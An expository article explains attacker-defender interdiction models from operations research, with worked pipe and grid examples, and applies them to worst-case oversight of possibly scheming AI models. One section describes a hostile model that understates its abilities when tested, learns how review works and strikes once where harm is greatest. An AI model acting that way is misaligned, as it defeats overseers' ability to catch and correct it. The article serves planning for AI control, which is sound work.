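# Attacker-defender interdiction models and worst-case oversight of AI systems

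## What attacker-defender models are and why they are proposed for AI oversight

An attacker-defender model is a mathematical model of a contest over a working system, such as a power grid or a fuel network. The attacker has limited means to damage the system, and the defender wants to keep it running at the lowest cost. A planner solves the model to find the most damaging attack possible with those means, and can then look for protections that would limit the damage. The models come from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and the use of scarce resources. Analysts have applied them to pipelines, electricity transmission, border patrols and missile defence. They are relevant to AI safety because some people in that field plan for a similar contest, in which the possible opponent is an AI model doing useful work for the people it might harm.

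### Accidents and opponents

Engineers usually design infrastructure to withstand accidents. A common standard for power grids, N−1 reliability, requires a system of N components to still meet all demand after losing any one of them. In fault-tree analysis, engineers identify the smallest combinations of failures that would bring a system down, and accept the system if those combinations are improbable enough. Both methods suit accidents, for which engineers have weather data, failure statistics and accident reports.

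They do much worse against someone who is looking for the weak combination. *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) shows this with a small imaginary fuel network. Two depots supply fourteen locations that need one barrel each. Sending a barrel over one link costs $1, and each undelivered barrel adds a $10 penalty. The network meets the N−1 standard because no single break cuts off any location. Undamaged, it costs $25 to run. The worst single break raises that to $33 because fuel has to take longer routes, but every location still gets its barrel. The worst pair of breaks cuts off five of the fourteen locations and raises the cost to $62, of which $50 is penalties.

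Suppose each link fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. That worst pair would then fail together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years, so an engineer worried only about accidents would be right to spend the money elsewhere. But a saboteur with a map and two explosive charges can destroy both links on any day they choose.

Real grids have the same weakness, according to Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*. They concluded that a lone attacker with a high-powered rifle could gravely damage an entire grid by shooting at highly reliable components in a few key substations. A component's reliability doesn't show how much damage its loss would cause, because it measures only how rarely the component fails on its own.

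Using an attacker-defender model doesn't require believing that anyone is planning an attack. Alderson and colleagues write that their attacker could just as well be Mother Nature or bad luck, and that they use it to find the worst losses, not to predict any particular adversary. If the attacker is only a way to search for those losses, it is no objection that real terrorists are less clever or less well informed. The objection becomes fair once a planner spends money on the result, because defending against an attack that nobody would find or attempt uses up budget that could have gone to something else.

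### Leaders, followers and the three model forms

Interdiction is a military word for stopping an enemy's movement of troops and supplies. In operations research, an interdiction model is any optimization model in which one side spends a limited budget to block or damage what the other side is trying to do. The analyst may well work for the interdicting side. For example, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, mention a model in which their own side is the attacker and uses embargoes, sanctions and military strikes to delay another country's nuclear weapons programme.

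Most of these models are Stackelberg games, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, and a follower sees the move, or the rule behind it, and then responds. The order of moves can decide the result. Suppose a city has three underground stations, where an attack would do damage of 10, 8 and 5, and one security team that makes the station it guards immune. If the city places the team first and the attacker sees where it is, the city does best to guard the station where an attack would do damage of 10, and the attacker strikes the one where it does 8. If the attacker had to commit first, the city would guard the target and lose nothing.

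Mathematically, a Stackelberg game is a bilevel program, an optimization problem that contains a second decision-maker's optimization problem. To evaluate a move, the leader must work out the follower's best reply, so evaluating each candidate solution to the outer problem requires solving the inner one. A trilevel program has a third problem inside the second.

Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, point out that the general definition is incomplete. A follower may have several replies that are equally good for the follower but not for the leader, so the problem has no definite answer until the modeller specifies which reply to expect. The basic attacker-defender models avoid this ambiguity because one side tries to raise the same quantity that the other tries to lower, so replies that tie for the follower also tie for the leader. The ambiguity returns when the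 two sides' objectives differ but are not exactly opposed.

In the forms used here, w is the defence plan, x is the attack plan and y is the operation of the system after the attack. The attack set X contains every attack plan the model allows, given an attack budget such as "at most two links".

In an attacker-defender model the attacker moves first, and the defender then runs the damaged system as well as possible:

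$$\max_{x \in X}\ \min_{y \in Y(x)}\ \text{cost}(y)$$

Here Y(x) is the set of actions still open to the operator after attack x. The attacker picks the x that makes the cost as high as possible, knowing that the operator will respond with the y that makes it as low as possible. The fuel network is an example. Brown and colleagues admit in the 2006 paper that "defender" is a misnomer for a player who only operates the system and protects nothing, but the name is still used.

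In a defender-attacker model the defender places protections first, choosing from a set W of affordable plans, and the attacker then chooses where to strike:

$$\min_{w \in W}\ \max_{x \in X}\ \text{loss}(w, x)$$

The three stations are one example, and so is a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, in the same 2006 paper. In that model, the defender places sensors and patrols, and an infiltrator then picks the route with the best chance of getting through. The form works when the loss from each attack is easy to state without a detailed account of how the rest of the system would adjust.

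A defender-attacker-defender model has all three moves. The defender protects, the attacker strikes, and the defender runs what is left:

$$\min_{w \in W}\ \max_{x \in X(w)}\ \min_{y \in Y(x)}\ \text{cost}(y)$$

X(w) is the set of attacks still possible once defence w is in place. On a power grid, w might be the lines to harden, x the lines the attacker cuts, and y the way the operator reroutes the power. Hardening (or fortification) means protecting a component so that an attack on it has no effect. For a given defence, the inner two steps yield the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss that any attack in X(w) can cause. The outer step picks the defence with the smallest worst-case loss.

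### From Soviet railways to American infrastructure

The first well-known problem of this kind concerned the railways of the Soviet bloc. In 1955 the mathematician T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross wrote a secret report on it for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation. The Pentagon declassified the report in 1999 at the request of Schrijver, who describes it in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012). Harris and Ross reduced the network to 44 railway districts and 105 connections. They found that it could carry 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union into Eastern Europe, and that one set of connections, labelled "the bottleneck", had a total capacity of exactly 163,000 tons. Since no traffic plan can carry more than a bottleneck lets through, the match showed that no plan could carry more and that no set with a smaller capacity would sever the network.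 Schrijver shows that Harris and Ross were looking for this set, the minimum cut, although later researchers took the maximum flow problem from their work. Harris and Ross also objected to treating a railway as a bundle of separate through lines, because an operator can reroute traffic even when all of those lines are out of action. The inner minimization over y likewise allows for an operator who adapts.

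A minimum cut identifies the links whose removal would stop all traffic, but not which links to attack when there are too few bombs to destroy them all. Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, worked out which single link an interdicting force should attack. A year later Wollmer (1964), in *Removing Arcs from a Network*, gave a method for finding the n links (or arcs) whose removal reduces the maximum flow most, for a class of networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. He proposed using it to find out how sensitive a road system is to repairs and traffic accidents. Kevin Wood's "Deterministic network interdiction" (1993) treated the problem as a contest between an interdictor with limited resources and an adversary who sends as much as possible through what remains, and showed how to combine their two nested problems into one.

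After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Wood and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, reversed the method to protect American infrastructure. According to *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014), the group set out the two-level forms in 2005 and the three-level form in 2006. "Red teams" of military officer-students did much of the work. They played the attacker, gathered data on a real system from public sources only, and then solved a model of it. The 2006 paper reports about 70 such case studies. The attackers could do more damage than the researchers had expected in some studies and less in others, and the best attack sometimes did not target the components that looked most important.

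One member of the group has since become a critic of the wider programme, which assumed that analysts could map a system, model it, find the weak points and fix them. In *Resilience in Infrastructure Systems*, a talk at a US defence research workshop, Alderson (2025) says that this is not working. He argues that nobody ever knows such a system completely, and that it keeps changing, so the model goes out of date. This criticism doesn't affect the mathematics of the models, but it does reduce the confidence one can place in a worst case, because that is only the worst of the attacks somebody thought to put in the attack set.

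### The AI case and the three choices

A scheming model is an AI model that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. AI control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from the intended ones. Typical methods are reviewing the system's work, requiring human approval for critical actions and restricting access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes control as one of its four research areas. According to the document, capabilities and behaviours that undermine control already pose a major challenge to safety testing in practice. One concern is that a model may recognise a test and understate what it can do. Another is that developers increasingly use AI systems for oversight.

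Planning for a scheming model raises similar questions to planning the defense of a power grid. Time for review is limited, a hostile model could do damage in many places, and it may choose where to act after learning how the review works. An error rate measured on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to the risk, just as a substation's failure statistics are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack. A scheming model could go wrong only once, on the task where it does the most harm, rather than at random on one task in a thousand.

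How useful the method is for AI oversight depends on three choices that every such model requires. The first is how much the attacker knows. In their 2006 paper, Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has a perfect model of how the defender will run the system. They argue that this is prudent because the defender will fare no worse if the attacker knows less, and they report that their red teams could often plan a devastating attack using only public sources. But they also found that secrecy and deception can be valuable, and a planner who assumes that the attacker knows everything gives up that advantage. An AI model might have a great deal of information about its oversight or very little, depending partly on what its overseers let it see.

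Another consideration is how well each side can search for its best move. Bilevel problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and in 2006 the Monterey group could solve its three-level model of a power grid only for a test system of modest size. Brown and colleagues warn that if defenders settle for an approximate worst attack, the real attacker may find a more damaging one. Infrastructure planners could reasonably hope to out-compute a band of saboteurs, but overseers have less reason to hope they can out-compute a highly capable AI model.

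Planners must also decide whether to guard against the worst case or the expected loss, which weights each event by its probability. Brown and colleagues argued in 2005 that civilian planners lack the military's long experience in judging which attacks are likely, and so should plan for what is possible. Worst-case planning may spend the budget on an event that never happens. If an AI model has broad access, the worst conceivable action may be so bad that a planner guarding against it would have to ban the model's use. Planning for the expected loss avoids this problem, but it requires estimates of how likely each event is, and an opponent who watches the defence can change those probabilities by striking somewhere else.

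## Describing the system and finding the worst attack on it

All three choices require a working model. In their 2014 tutorial, Alderson and colleagues divide model-building into seven steps. In the first four, the analyst models how an operator runs the system, lists the damage it might suffer, adds that damage to the model, and lets an attacker choose the damage. The last three steps add the defender's protections. Alderson and colleagues advise against writing down the operator, attacker and defender levels all at once. Most of the effort goes into modeling everyday operation, and adding an attacker afterwards is fairly quick.

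A small example illustrates all four steps. Oil flows from a source to a sink through one junction. Pipes A, B and C lead from the source to the junction and can carry 6, 2 and 2 units a day, respectively. Pipes D and E lead from the junction to the sink and can carry 5 units a day each. Each stage has a total capacity of 10, so 10 units a day get through.

### How the operator runs the system

An operator model is an optimization problem whose solution is the best way to run the system in its present condition. It consists of the activities that the operator controls, the limits on those activities, and a measure of how well the system performs. In the pipe example the activities are the five flows. The limits are the capacities, plus the rule that whatever enters the junction must also leave it. The measure is the amount delivered:

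$$\max_{y \ge 0}\ y_A + y_B + y_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_A + y_B + y_C = y_D + y_E,$$
$$y_A \le 6,\quad y_B \le 2,\quad y_C \le 2,\quad y_D \le 5,\quad y_E \le 5.$$

The tutorial's main example, the Soviet railway of 1955, has the same form with many more lines. Like Harris and Ross before them, Alderson and colleagues add up tonnage over a single period and leave out timetables and sidings. That is enough detail to answer the original question of how much military cargo the railway could move quickly. Studying delays would require a different model of the same tracks.

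Total delivery is a good measure when delivery matters far more than its cost, as with fuel for a military operation. For a power grid, Alderson and colleagues use the cost of generation plus the economic cost of unmet demand over a typical working day, and for a highway network, they use the average rush-hour travel time. The operator also differs between systems. Staff in a control room make central decisions for a grid, while thousands of highway drivers each pick their own route, so a highway model has to predict the traffic pattern that results from their choices.

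The measure also decides which attack counts as the worst. The tutorial illustrates this with two imaginary events. Event A shuts a system down completely, but full service returns after nine days. Event B interrupts only 45% of the service, but 20% is still missing three weeks later. A is worse on the first day, but B may well have the worse total over three weeks. This problem arises in power grids, where crews can repair a line within days but a large transformer can take many months to replace because few spares exist. In their 2005 paper, Brown and colleagues therefore count the energy that customers go without until the repairs are complete. They price unmet demand at $1,000 per megawatt-hour and generation at $10, so the model's attacker gains much more from causing blackouts than from raising fuel costs.

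An operator model must also have a solution after every possible attack. If the model requires the operator to serve every customer, a bad enough attack makes this impossible, and the software reports only that the problem has no solution. Modellers avoid this by letting the operator leave demand unmet for a high penalty. The total penalty then shows whether the system has broken down, and how badly.

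A weaker point is the assumption that the operator always finds the best response. The computed "worst case" is the worst attack followed by the best possible recovery, so it understates the loss if the control room is slow or makes mistakes. Brown and colleagues recognized this in 2005, but thought that, while a simple adjustment to the costs could account for some kinds of inefficiency, a general model of a bad operator would be hard to solve and even harder to justify. Modelling what operators normally do also has drawbacks. Alderson and colleagues point out that standard procedures may be poor policy far outside the normal range, and that they don't show how much better another response would have been.

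### What the attacker can damage

An attack plan x has one entry for each component, which is 1 if the attacker strikes it and 0 if not. When only a few events are of concern, the analyst can list them one by one. Otherwise the analyst defines the attack set by rules, the simplest of which is a limit on the number of strikes:

$$X = \{\, x : x_i \in \{0,1\},\ \textstyle\sum_i x_i \le k \,\}.$$

With five pipes and a budget of two strikes, this set contains 16 plans, including the plan of doing nothing. It grows quickly with the size of the system. The Soviet network has 105 connections, and there are more than 22 billion ways to choose seven of them.

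Better rules make the set of possible attacks more realistic. Some targets are harder to destroy than others, so the 2005 study of a section of the US power grid measures the attacker's budget in people. One terrorist can bring down a line, two can destroy a transformer, and three a substation. For a group of ten, the software found a plan that hit three substations and one line, out of about 500 substations and 5,000 lines. At its peak, the resulting power shortage equalled the needs of nearly three million residential customers. Other rules describe components that fail together. When two power lines hang from the same towers, Brown and colleagues let one attack bring down both. Several pumps that depend on one electricity supply can likewise be treated as a single target.

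Leaving something out of the attack set amounts to assuming it is safe. In a study of Saudi oil pipelines, the 2005 paper treats the largest oil field and two Persian Gulf ports as too well guarded to attack. This may have been reasonable, but it was a judgment about guards that the optimization could not test.

The attacker's budget is usually a guess. Intelligence reports might suggest how many squads an enemy can field, or the operator may have a sense of how many components could plausibly fail at once. For substations, Brown and colleagues suggest ten as a cautious ceiling because they doubt that terrorists could strike more than that at once in one region. Operators can guess far too low. When Alderson and colleagues asked the operator of an electric grid about losing several major components together, he answered that it "just can't happen", because single failures were rare and his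 crews repaired them quickly. The tutorial's counterexample is the Union Pacific Railroad. In 1997 and 1998, without any attack, a derailment near Houston, unscheduled maintenance on an important line, labour trouble on the neighbouring Mexican railroad and unusual conditions at competing railroads combined to nearly bankrupt the company.

### Letting the attacker choose

The obvious way to put damage into the model is to remove the capacity of whatever the attacker hits. The limit on pipe A becomes $y_A \le 6(1 - x_A)$, which is 6 if the pipe is intact and 0 if the attacker has cut it. Alderson and colleagues recommend a less natural method. They leave every capacity as it was and charge the operator a penalty for using a damaged component. With their penalty of 2 per unit, the operator of the five pipes maximizes

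$$y_A + y_B + y_C - 2\,(x_A y_A + x_B y_B + x_C y_C + x_D y_D + x_E y_E).$$

A delivered unit is worth 1, and sending it through a cut pipe carries a penalty of 2, so the operator never uses a cut pipe. The amount delivered is therefore the same as if the pipe had been removed. The model uses a penalty instead of removing the pipe for a computational reason, which becomes clear when the two players' problems have to be combined.

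In the fourth step the attacker chooses x. Because the example measures delivery and not cost, the attacker minimizes and the operator maximizes:

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{y \in Y}\ \Big[\, y_A + y_B + y_C - 2\textstyle\sum_i x_i y_i \,\Big],$$

where Y contains the flows that obey the capacities and the junction rule. This is the attacker-defender model with its sign reversed, and the attack it identifies is the same.

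A network of five pipes is small enough to solve by hand. All the oil must pass through both stages, so the stage with less remaining capacity sets the flow. The attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting the cuts between stages, and the best plan is to cut the k largest pipes in one stage. Subtracting the capacity of each stage's k largest pipes from that stage's total gives two values, and the smaller is the flow that remains after the worst attack.

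| Cuts | Capacity left in A, B, C | Capacity left in D, E | Worst residual flow | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | D and E |

### Why ranked lists mislead

Pipe A is the best single target in this system, but it is not in the best pair. Cutting A and any other pipe leaves at least 2 units flowing, while cutting D and E stops all flow.

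Suppose an analyst ranks the pipes by the damage from cutting each one alone. A comes first with a loss of 6, D and E follow with 5 each, and B and C come last with 2 each. The analyst then takes the top two, A and D, as the worst double attack. Cutting both leaves 4 units, the same as cutting A alone, because E can still carry everything B and C deliver. The analyst would report that a second cut does no further harm, even though two cuts can shut the system down.

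Ranked lists are nevertheless standard practice. According to Brown and colleagues, military planners typically draw up a prioritized list of assets to defend and pass it to the people who set the budget. But such a list always builds the best set of three by adding one item to the best set of two. They compare this to a town that would station a single bomb-disposal truck in the centre but, with money for two, would choose two quite different places. Eisenberg and Alderson (2024), in a textbook chapter on military energy supply (*Operational Energy Vulnerability and Resilience*), still describe listing and ranking assets as one of two common ways to define a system, and mark it "not recommended".

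The same thing happens with real data. One of the Monterey red teams used passenger-revenue figures from the internet to find the airport where an attack would do the most financial harm to a large US airline. The best single target was in what the 2005 paper calls City A, but the best two targets were in Cities B and C. The tutorial has a longer example from a real but anonymous power system, which Alderson and colleagues solved separately for every budget from one attacker to twelve. Three attackers could destroy one of the substations, but its importance depended on what else the attacker could destroy at the same time. It appeared in none of the worst attacks with five or fewer attackers and in all of those with six or more.

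Ranking targets sometimes works. In the Saudi study, Brown and colleagues took the role of a terrorist organization that wanted to cut output from a capacity of about 10 million barrels a day to 4 million, a level at which bank analysts expected worldwide economic distress. The best single target, a pipeline junction at Qatif, left 8.7 million. The best pair added one of the two pipelines that cross the country to the port of Yanbu and left 5.8 million. The best three added the other pipeline and left 3.7 million. Each set of targets contains the one before it, so a ranked list would have been correct. But the analysts could know this only after solving the problem for one, two and three targets, which made the list unnecessary.

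This is one reason to solve for a range of budgets, and the other is that nobody knows the true budget. Alderson and colleagues call the plot of remaining performance against attack size a resilience curve. For the undefended Soviet railway, the curve falls in a nearly straight line from 163,000 tons to about 50,000 after four cuts and zero after seven. A system that can absorb small attacks has a curve that stays flat for the first few losses and then drops, while a system with a single critical weakness has one that drops at once. A planner who computes only one point can't tell the two apart, and may not notice that one more attacker would double the damage.

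### Turning two problems into one

Larger systems need a computer, and ordinary optimization software can't directly handle a problem in which one player maximizes what the other minimizes. In their 2006 paper, Brown and colleagues give a general method for any system whose operation they can describe as a linear program. In a linear program, the objective and all the limits are sums of activities multiplied by fixed numbers. The operator's problem is

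$$\min_{y \ge 0}\ c^{\top} y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ay = b, \quad Fy \le u.$$

Here c lists the cost of each activity. The equations $Ay = b$ are rules that no attack changes, such as the balance of flow at a junction. The inequalities $Fy \le u$ impose the capacities of the assets that an attacker might hit. In their oil pipeline model, for instance, y includes the flow in each pipe, the unused supply and the unmet demand, each with its own cost.

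The method relies on duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that approaches the same answer from the opposite side. In the pipe example, suppose the operator wants to prove that no more than 10 units can get through. The operator can give each unit of capacity in each pipe a weight, chosen so that the weights along every route from source to sink add up to at least 1. Each delivered unit then uses capacity with a total weight of at least 1, so the number of units delivered can't exceed the total weight of all the capacity in the system. With a weight of 1 in pipes A, B and C and 0 in D and E, that total is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, so no more than 10 units can get through.

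The dual problem is to find the prices that make this total as small as possible. When a linear program has a solution, the smallest total equals the largest flow. The match Harris and Ross found between the railway's traffic and its bottleneck is an example of this.

Duality helps because it reverses the operator's direction. The attacker wants to minimize the flow, and the operator's maximum flow equals the minimum of the dual. Both parts are now minimizations, so one program can choose the attack and the prices together. For the five pipes, with a penalty of 1 for using a cut pipe, that program is

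$$\min_{x,\beta,q}\ 6\beta_A + 2\beta_B + 2\beta_C + 5\beta_D + 5\beta_E$$
$$\text{subject to} \quad \beta_i + x_i \ge 1 - q \ \ (i = A, B, C), \qquad \beta_i + x_i \ge q \ \ (i = D, E),$$
$$\textstyle\sum_i x_i \le k, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \beta_i \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

The variable $\beta_i$ is the marginal value of capacity in pipe i, and q is the part of each route's total that falls on the second stage. The two constraints ensure that the $\beta_i$ and the penalties add up to at least 1 along every route. Cutting pipe i sets $x_i$ to 1, so the penalty meets the requirement and $\beta_i$ can drop to zero. With one cut, the best choice is to cut A and set q = 0. Only B and C then need $\beta_i = 1$, and the total is 4. With two cuts, the best choice is to cut D and E and set q = 1, and the total is 0. Both totals match the table above. The operator's flows no longer appear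 in the problem, but solving the operator model once for the chosen attack recovers them.

In the general form, the attacker-defender model with penalties is

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \min_{y \ge 0}\ (c + F^{\top}Px)^{\top} y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ay = b, \quad Fy \le u,$$

where the matrix P holds the penalty for each asset. Replacing the inner problem by its dual gives

$$\max_{x \in X,\ \theta,\ \beta \le 0}\ b^{\top}\theta + u^{\top}\beta \quad \text{subject to} \quad A^{\top}\theta + F^{\top}\beta - F^{\top}Px \le c.$$

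The new variables θ and β measure how much the operator's cost changes per unit increase in $b$, the right-hand side of the rules $Ay = b$, and in the capacities, respectively. β is never positive because extra capacity cannot raise the operator's cost. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables, here the attacker's yes-or-no choices, must be whole numbers. Commercial software solves such problems routinely, although it can still fail on the largest ones.

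Penalties keep the dual linear, because the attacker's choice x appears in its constraints without being multiplied by another unknown. If the attack removed capacity directly, the dual would contain the product of x and the dual variable for that capacity, which is not linear. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues describe the usual remedy in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization*, which is to replace each product with a new variable and additional constraints.

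Penalties have to be large enough to deter the operator from using a damaged asset after any attack in the set. In the oil pipeline model, the price of unmet demand is large enough, since a pipe's capacity can't be worth more than the shortage it prevents. For maximum flow, a penalty of 1 is enough, as Kleinert and colleagues note. Unnecessarily large penalties make the problem harder to solve. The software typically begins by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which yields a quick bound on the answer. With one cut allowed in the pipe example and a penalty of 1, this bound is 4, which happens to be the exact answer. With a penalty of 2, half a cut at D and half a cut at E are enough to put both pipes out of use, and the bound falls to 0. This bound is still valid, but it doesn't show which pipe to cut, so the software has to search more. Brown and colleagues therefore advise modellers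 to look for the smallest penalties that work.

The procedure requires the operator's choices to be continuous, like the flow in a pipe. If the operator also makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a generator, the dual may no longer match the operator's true optimum. Analysts then need another method, usually some version of a loop.

### A loop between planner and operator

In 1962, J. F. Benders published the method now called Benders decomposition. Applied to an attack problem, it alternates between an attack planner and a system operator. The planner keeps a list of the operating plans seen so far and proposes the attack that would do the most damage if those plans were the operator's only options. The operator then finds the best response to that attack. The planner adds any new plan to the list and proposes another attack.

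For the five pipes, with two cuts allowed and a penalty of 1, the list starts with the undamaged plan, in which every pipe is full. The loop then runs as follows.

| Round | Attack proposed | Flow the planner expects | Flow the operator achieves | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and D | −1 | 4 | sends 4 units through B, C and E |
| 2 | A and E | 0 | 4 | sends 4 units through B, C and D |
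| 3 | D and E | 0 | 0 | nothing gets through |

In round 1 the planner subtracts the 6 units in A and the 5 units in D from the original 10 and gets −1. The result is negative because some of the oil passes through both pipes, so the penalty counts it twice. The operator responds by using E in place of D, and far more oil gets through than the planner estimated. In round 2 the planner takes that response into account and finds two attacks that appear to stop the flow, A with E and D with E. The planner happens to try A with E, and the operator switches back to D. By round 3, only D with E still appears to stop everything, and the operator has no way around it.

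The two columns of flows also show when to stop. The flow the planner expects can't be higher than the true worst case, because the operator may have better responses that aren't yet on the list. The flow the operator achieves can't be lower than the true worst case, because it results from one particular attack. When the two flows are equal, the planner has found a worst attack and proved that no other is worse. Here the planner did this after trying three of the ten possible pairs. On a large system, analysts usually stop when the gap is small enough or after a set number of rounds. If they stop after a set number of rounds, a worse attack may remain undiscovered, and the gap shows how much worse it could be.

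### The Strategic Petroleum Reserve

Brown and colleagues used the oil pipeline version of the model to study a part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in Louisiana. The whole reserve then held 700 million barrels of crude oil in underground caverns, about two months' supply for the country. The part they studied has two storage sites, Bayou Choctaw and West Hackberry, and a network of pumps and pipelines that connects them to four refineries, four ports and 14 export pipelines. A red team built the model with estimated pipeline capacities and pumping rates.

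The scenario was a national emergency in which the government needed as much oil as possible, so Brown and colleagues measured loss as the reduction in maximum output. They say the network was small enough for the full three-level model, but they chose to imagine analysts who were just starting work and wanted to get a feel for the problem. They therefore wrote down three defence options and computed the best attacks on each for an increasing number of targets.

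- **Option A, no defence.** Destroying two components, the storage sites themselves, reduces output to zero.
- **Option B, protecting a backbone.** The analysts found a set of core components that links both storage sites to many parts of the distribution network that normally back one another up. With this backbone protected, an attacker must destroy at least seven other components before output falls below half.
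- **Option C, protecting a zone of ten miles' radius around each storage site.** Three-quarters of the system's capacity survives any number of attacks.

The result for option A is unsurprising, since a network with two sources delivers nothing once both are gone. The backbone is more interesting, because finding it requires knowing which routes can replace one another after an attack. Judged by output alone, option C looks stronger than B, because it guarantees a higher minimum without requiring a guess about the attacker's budget. But the guarantee holds only if guards can make everything inside the zones invulnerable, and a circle of ten miles' radius covers about 314 square miles. Brown and colleagues didn't estimate what either plan would cost, so their results don't show which is the better use of money. Because they picked the options by hand, a fourth plan might protect more oil than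 any of the three at the same cost.

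## Choosing what to protect

Brown and colleagues thought of the three plans for the petroleum reserve themselves and then computed attacks on each one. A defender-attacker-defender model instead lets the planner search every plan that the defence budget allows for the one with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$\min_{w \in W}\ \max_{x \in X(w)}\ \min_{y \in Y(x)}\ \text{cost}(y).$$

Again, w is the defence plan, x is the attack plan and y is the operation of the system after the attack. A budget, such as "at most eight lines", usually limits the set W, but W can also include plans to build new components. In their 2014 tutorial, Alderson and colleagues treat a new section of railway track as one more component that the planner can pay for.

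Most of these models assume that hardening works perfectly, but real fences and guards only make a successful attack less likely. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (2024) drops this assumption. In its version of the maximum-flow problem, defence and attack both change the probabilities of losing capacity.

### Hardening the five pipes

In the five-pipe example, let $w_i$ be 1 if the planner hardens pipe i and 0 if not. Attacking a hardened pipe has no effect, so the penalty applies only when $x_i = 1$ and $w_i = 0$:

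$$\max_{w \in W}\ \min_{x \in X}\ \max_{y \in Y}\ \Big[\, y_A + y_B + y_C - 2\textstyle\sum_i x_i (1 - w_i)\, y_i \,\Big].$$

The example measures how much oil is delivered, so the planner and the operator both maximize it. Suppose the attacker can cut two pipes. Without any defence, cutting D and E stops all the oil. For several defences, the table shows the flow that remains after the worst two cuts and after the worst single cut.

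| Hardened pipes | Flow after the worst single cut | Flow after the worst two cuts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| D and E | 4 | 2 |
| A and D | 5 | 5 |

Pipe A looks like the obvious choice, since it is the largest pipe and the target of the best single attack. But hardening it does nothing against an attacker with two cuts, who was going to cut D and E anyway. Hardening D is better. The attacker can no longer close the second stage, so the best remaining attack is on A and one of the small pipes, which leaves 2 units. (Hardening E instead of D has the same effect.)

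With money to protect two pipes, the best choice is A and D, which leaves 5 units. The attacker's best move is then to cut E, and a second cut does no further damage. Protecting A adds nothing on its own but adds 3 units once D is protected, so a planner who valued each protection separately would never pay for A.

In some systems, the best defence also depends on the attack budget. If the planner has money to harden only one pipe, it should be A when the attacker can make one cut and D when the attacker can make two. But *Proactive Robust Hardening of Resilient Power Distribution Network* (2025) tested a local distribution network with 33 buses (the junctions of a power grid) and found that the best hardening scheme stayed the same when the attack grew to six failures, although the share of unmet demand rose to 47.4%.

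### Proposing a defence and attacking it

With five pipes, there are only ten pairs to harden and ten pairs to cut, so checking every combination is easy. Full enumeration also works for some real problems, such as Alderson and colleagues' example of the seven bridges in the San Francisco Bay Area. There are 35 ways to protect three bridges and 21 ways to attack two, so an analyst has to run a traffic model only 735 times to find the best choice.

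Larger systems need another method. Duality can merge the attacker's problem with the operator's, but it usually can't absorb the defender's problem as well, because the attacker's choices are yes-or-no. Planners therefore use a loop. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, describe one with these steps:

1. Propose a defence. The first proposal is to protect nothing.
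2. Compute the worst attack on that defence.
3. Add the attack to a list, and find the defence that does best against every attack on the list.
4. Return to step 2 with the new defence, and stop when the loss the planner expects equals the loss the attacker can cause.

In step 3 the planner chooses a defence together with a separate operating plan for each listed attack. With K attacks on the list, the problem is

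$$\min_{w \in W,\ y^1, \dots, y^K,\ z}\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge f(w, x^k, y^k), \quad y^k \in Y(w) \quad (k = 1, \dots, K).$$

Here f is the operating cost, including penalties for using damaged components, and Y(w) is the set of operating plans that defence w makes possible. Each attack has its own plan $y^k$, so the operator can still respond differently to each one. The defender and the operator both want z to be small, so a single minimization covers both. Every new attack adds a constraint on z and a new set of operating variables, or columns, so power engineers call the method column-and-constraint generation. *Electric power system security* (2025) uses a modified version to plan against attackers who combine computer intrusion with physical damage.

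With money to harden two of the five pipes and an attacker who can cut two, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Defence proposed | Flow the planner expects | Worst attack on it | Flow that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 | D and E | 0 |
| 2 | D and E | 10 | A and B | 2 |
| 3 | A and D | 5 | E and B | 5 |

After round 1 the planner knows of one attack and blocks it completely. The attacker then attacks the first stage instead, and only 2 units get through. The planner now needs a defence that copes with both attacks. Hardening A and D leaves 5 units after the first attack and 8 after the second, so the planner expects 5. The worst attack on this defence also leaves 5, so the loop ends.

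As in the loop that finds attacks, the search can stop when the latest flows in the two columns are equal. No defence can guarantee more than the planner expects, and the latest defence guarantees the flow that remains, so at that point no other defence can do better.

The loop eventually ends if both sides solve their problems exactly. If the worst attack is already on the list, the planner has allowed for it, so the two figures match and the loop stops. Otherwise the attack is added to the list, which can't grow forever because the number of possible attacks is finite. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) proves this for a loop used to divide a network of electric-car chargers into segments so that an attacker can't use the chargers to overload power lines. According to the paper, the loop may take a long time on large grids.

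The guarantee depends on step 2. If the software misses the worst attack, the defence will look safer than it is. Alderson and colleagues therefore judge each defence by the proven upper limit on the damage an attack could do, which may be higher than the damage from the attack they found. Random sampling provides no such limit. Their 2014 tutorial compares the optimal attack on the Soviet railway with 10,000 random ones for each number of cuts from one to seven. The most damaging random attack did far less damage than the optimal one, and an analyst with only the random results could not have known this.

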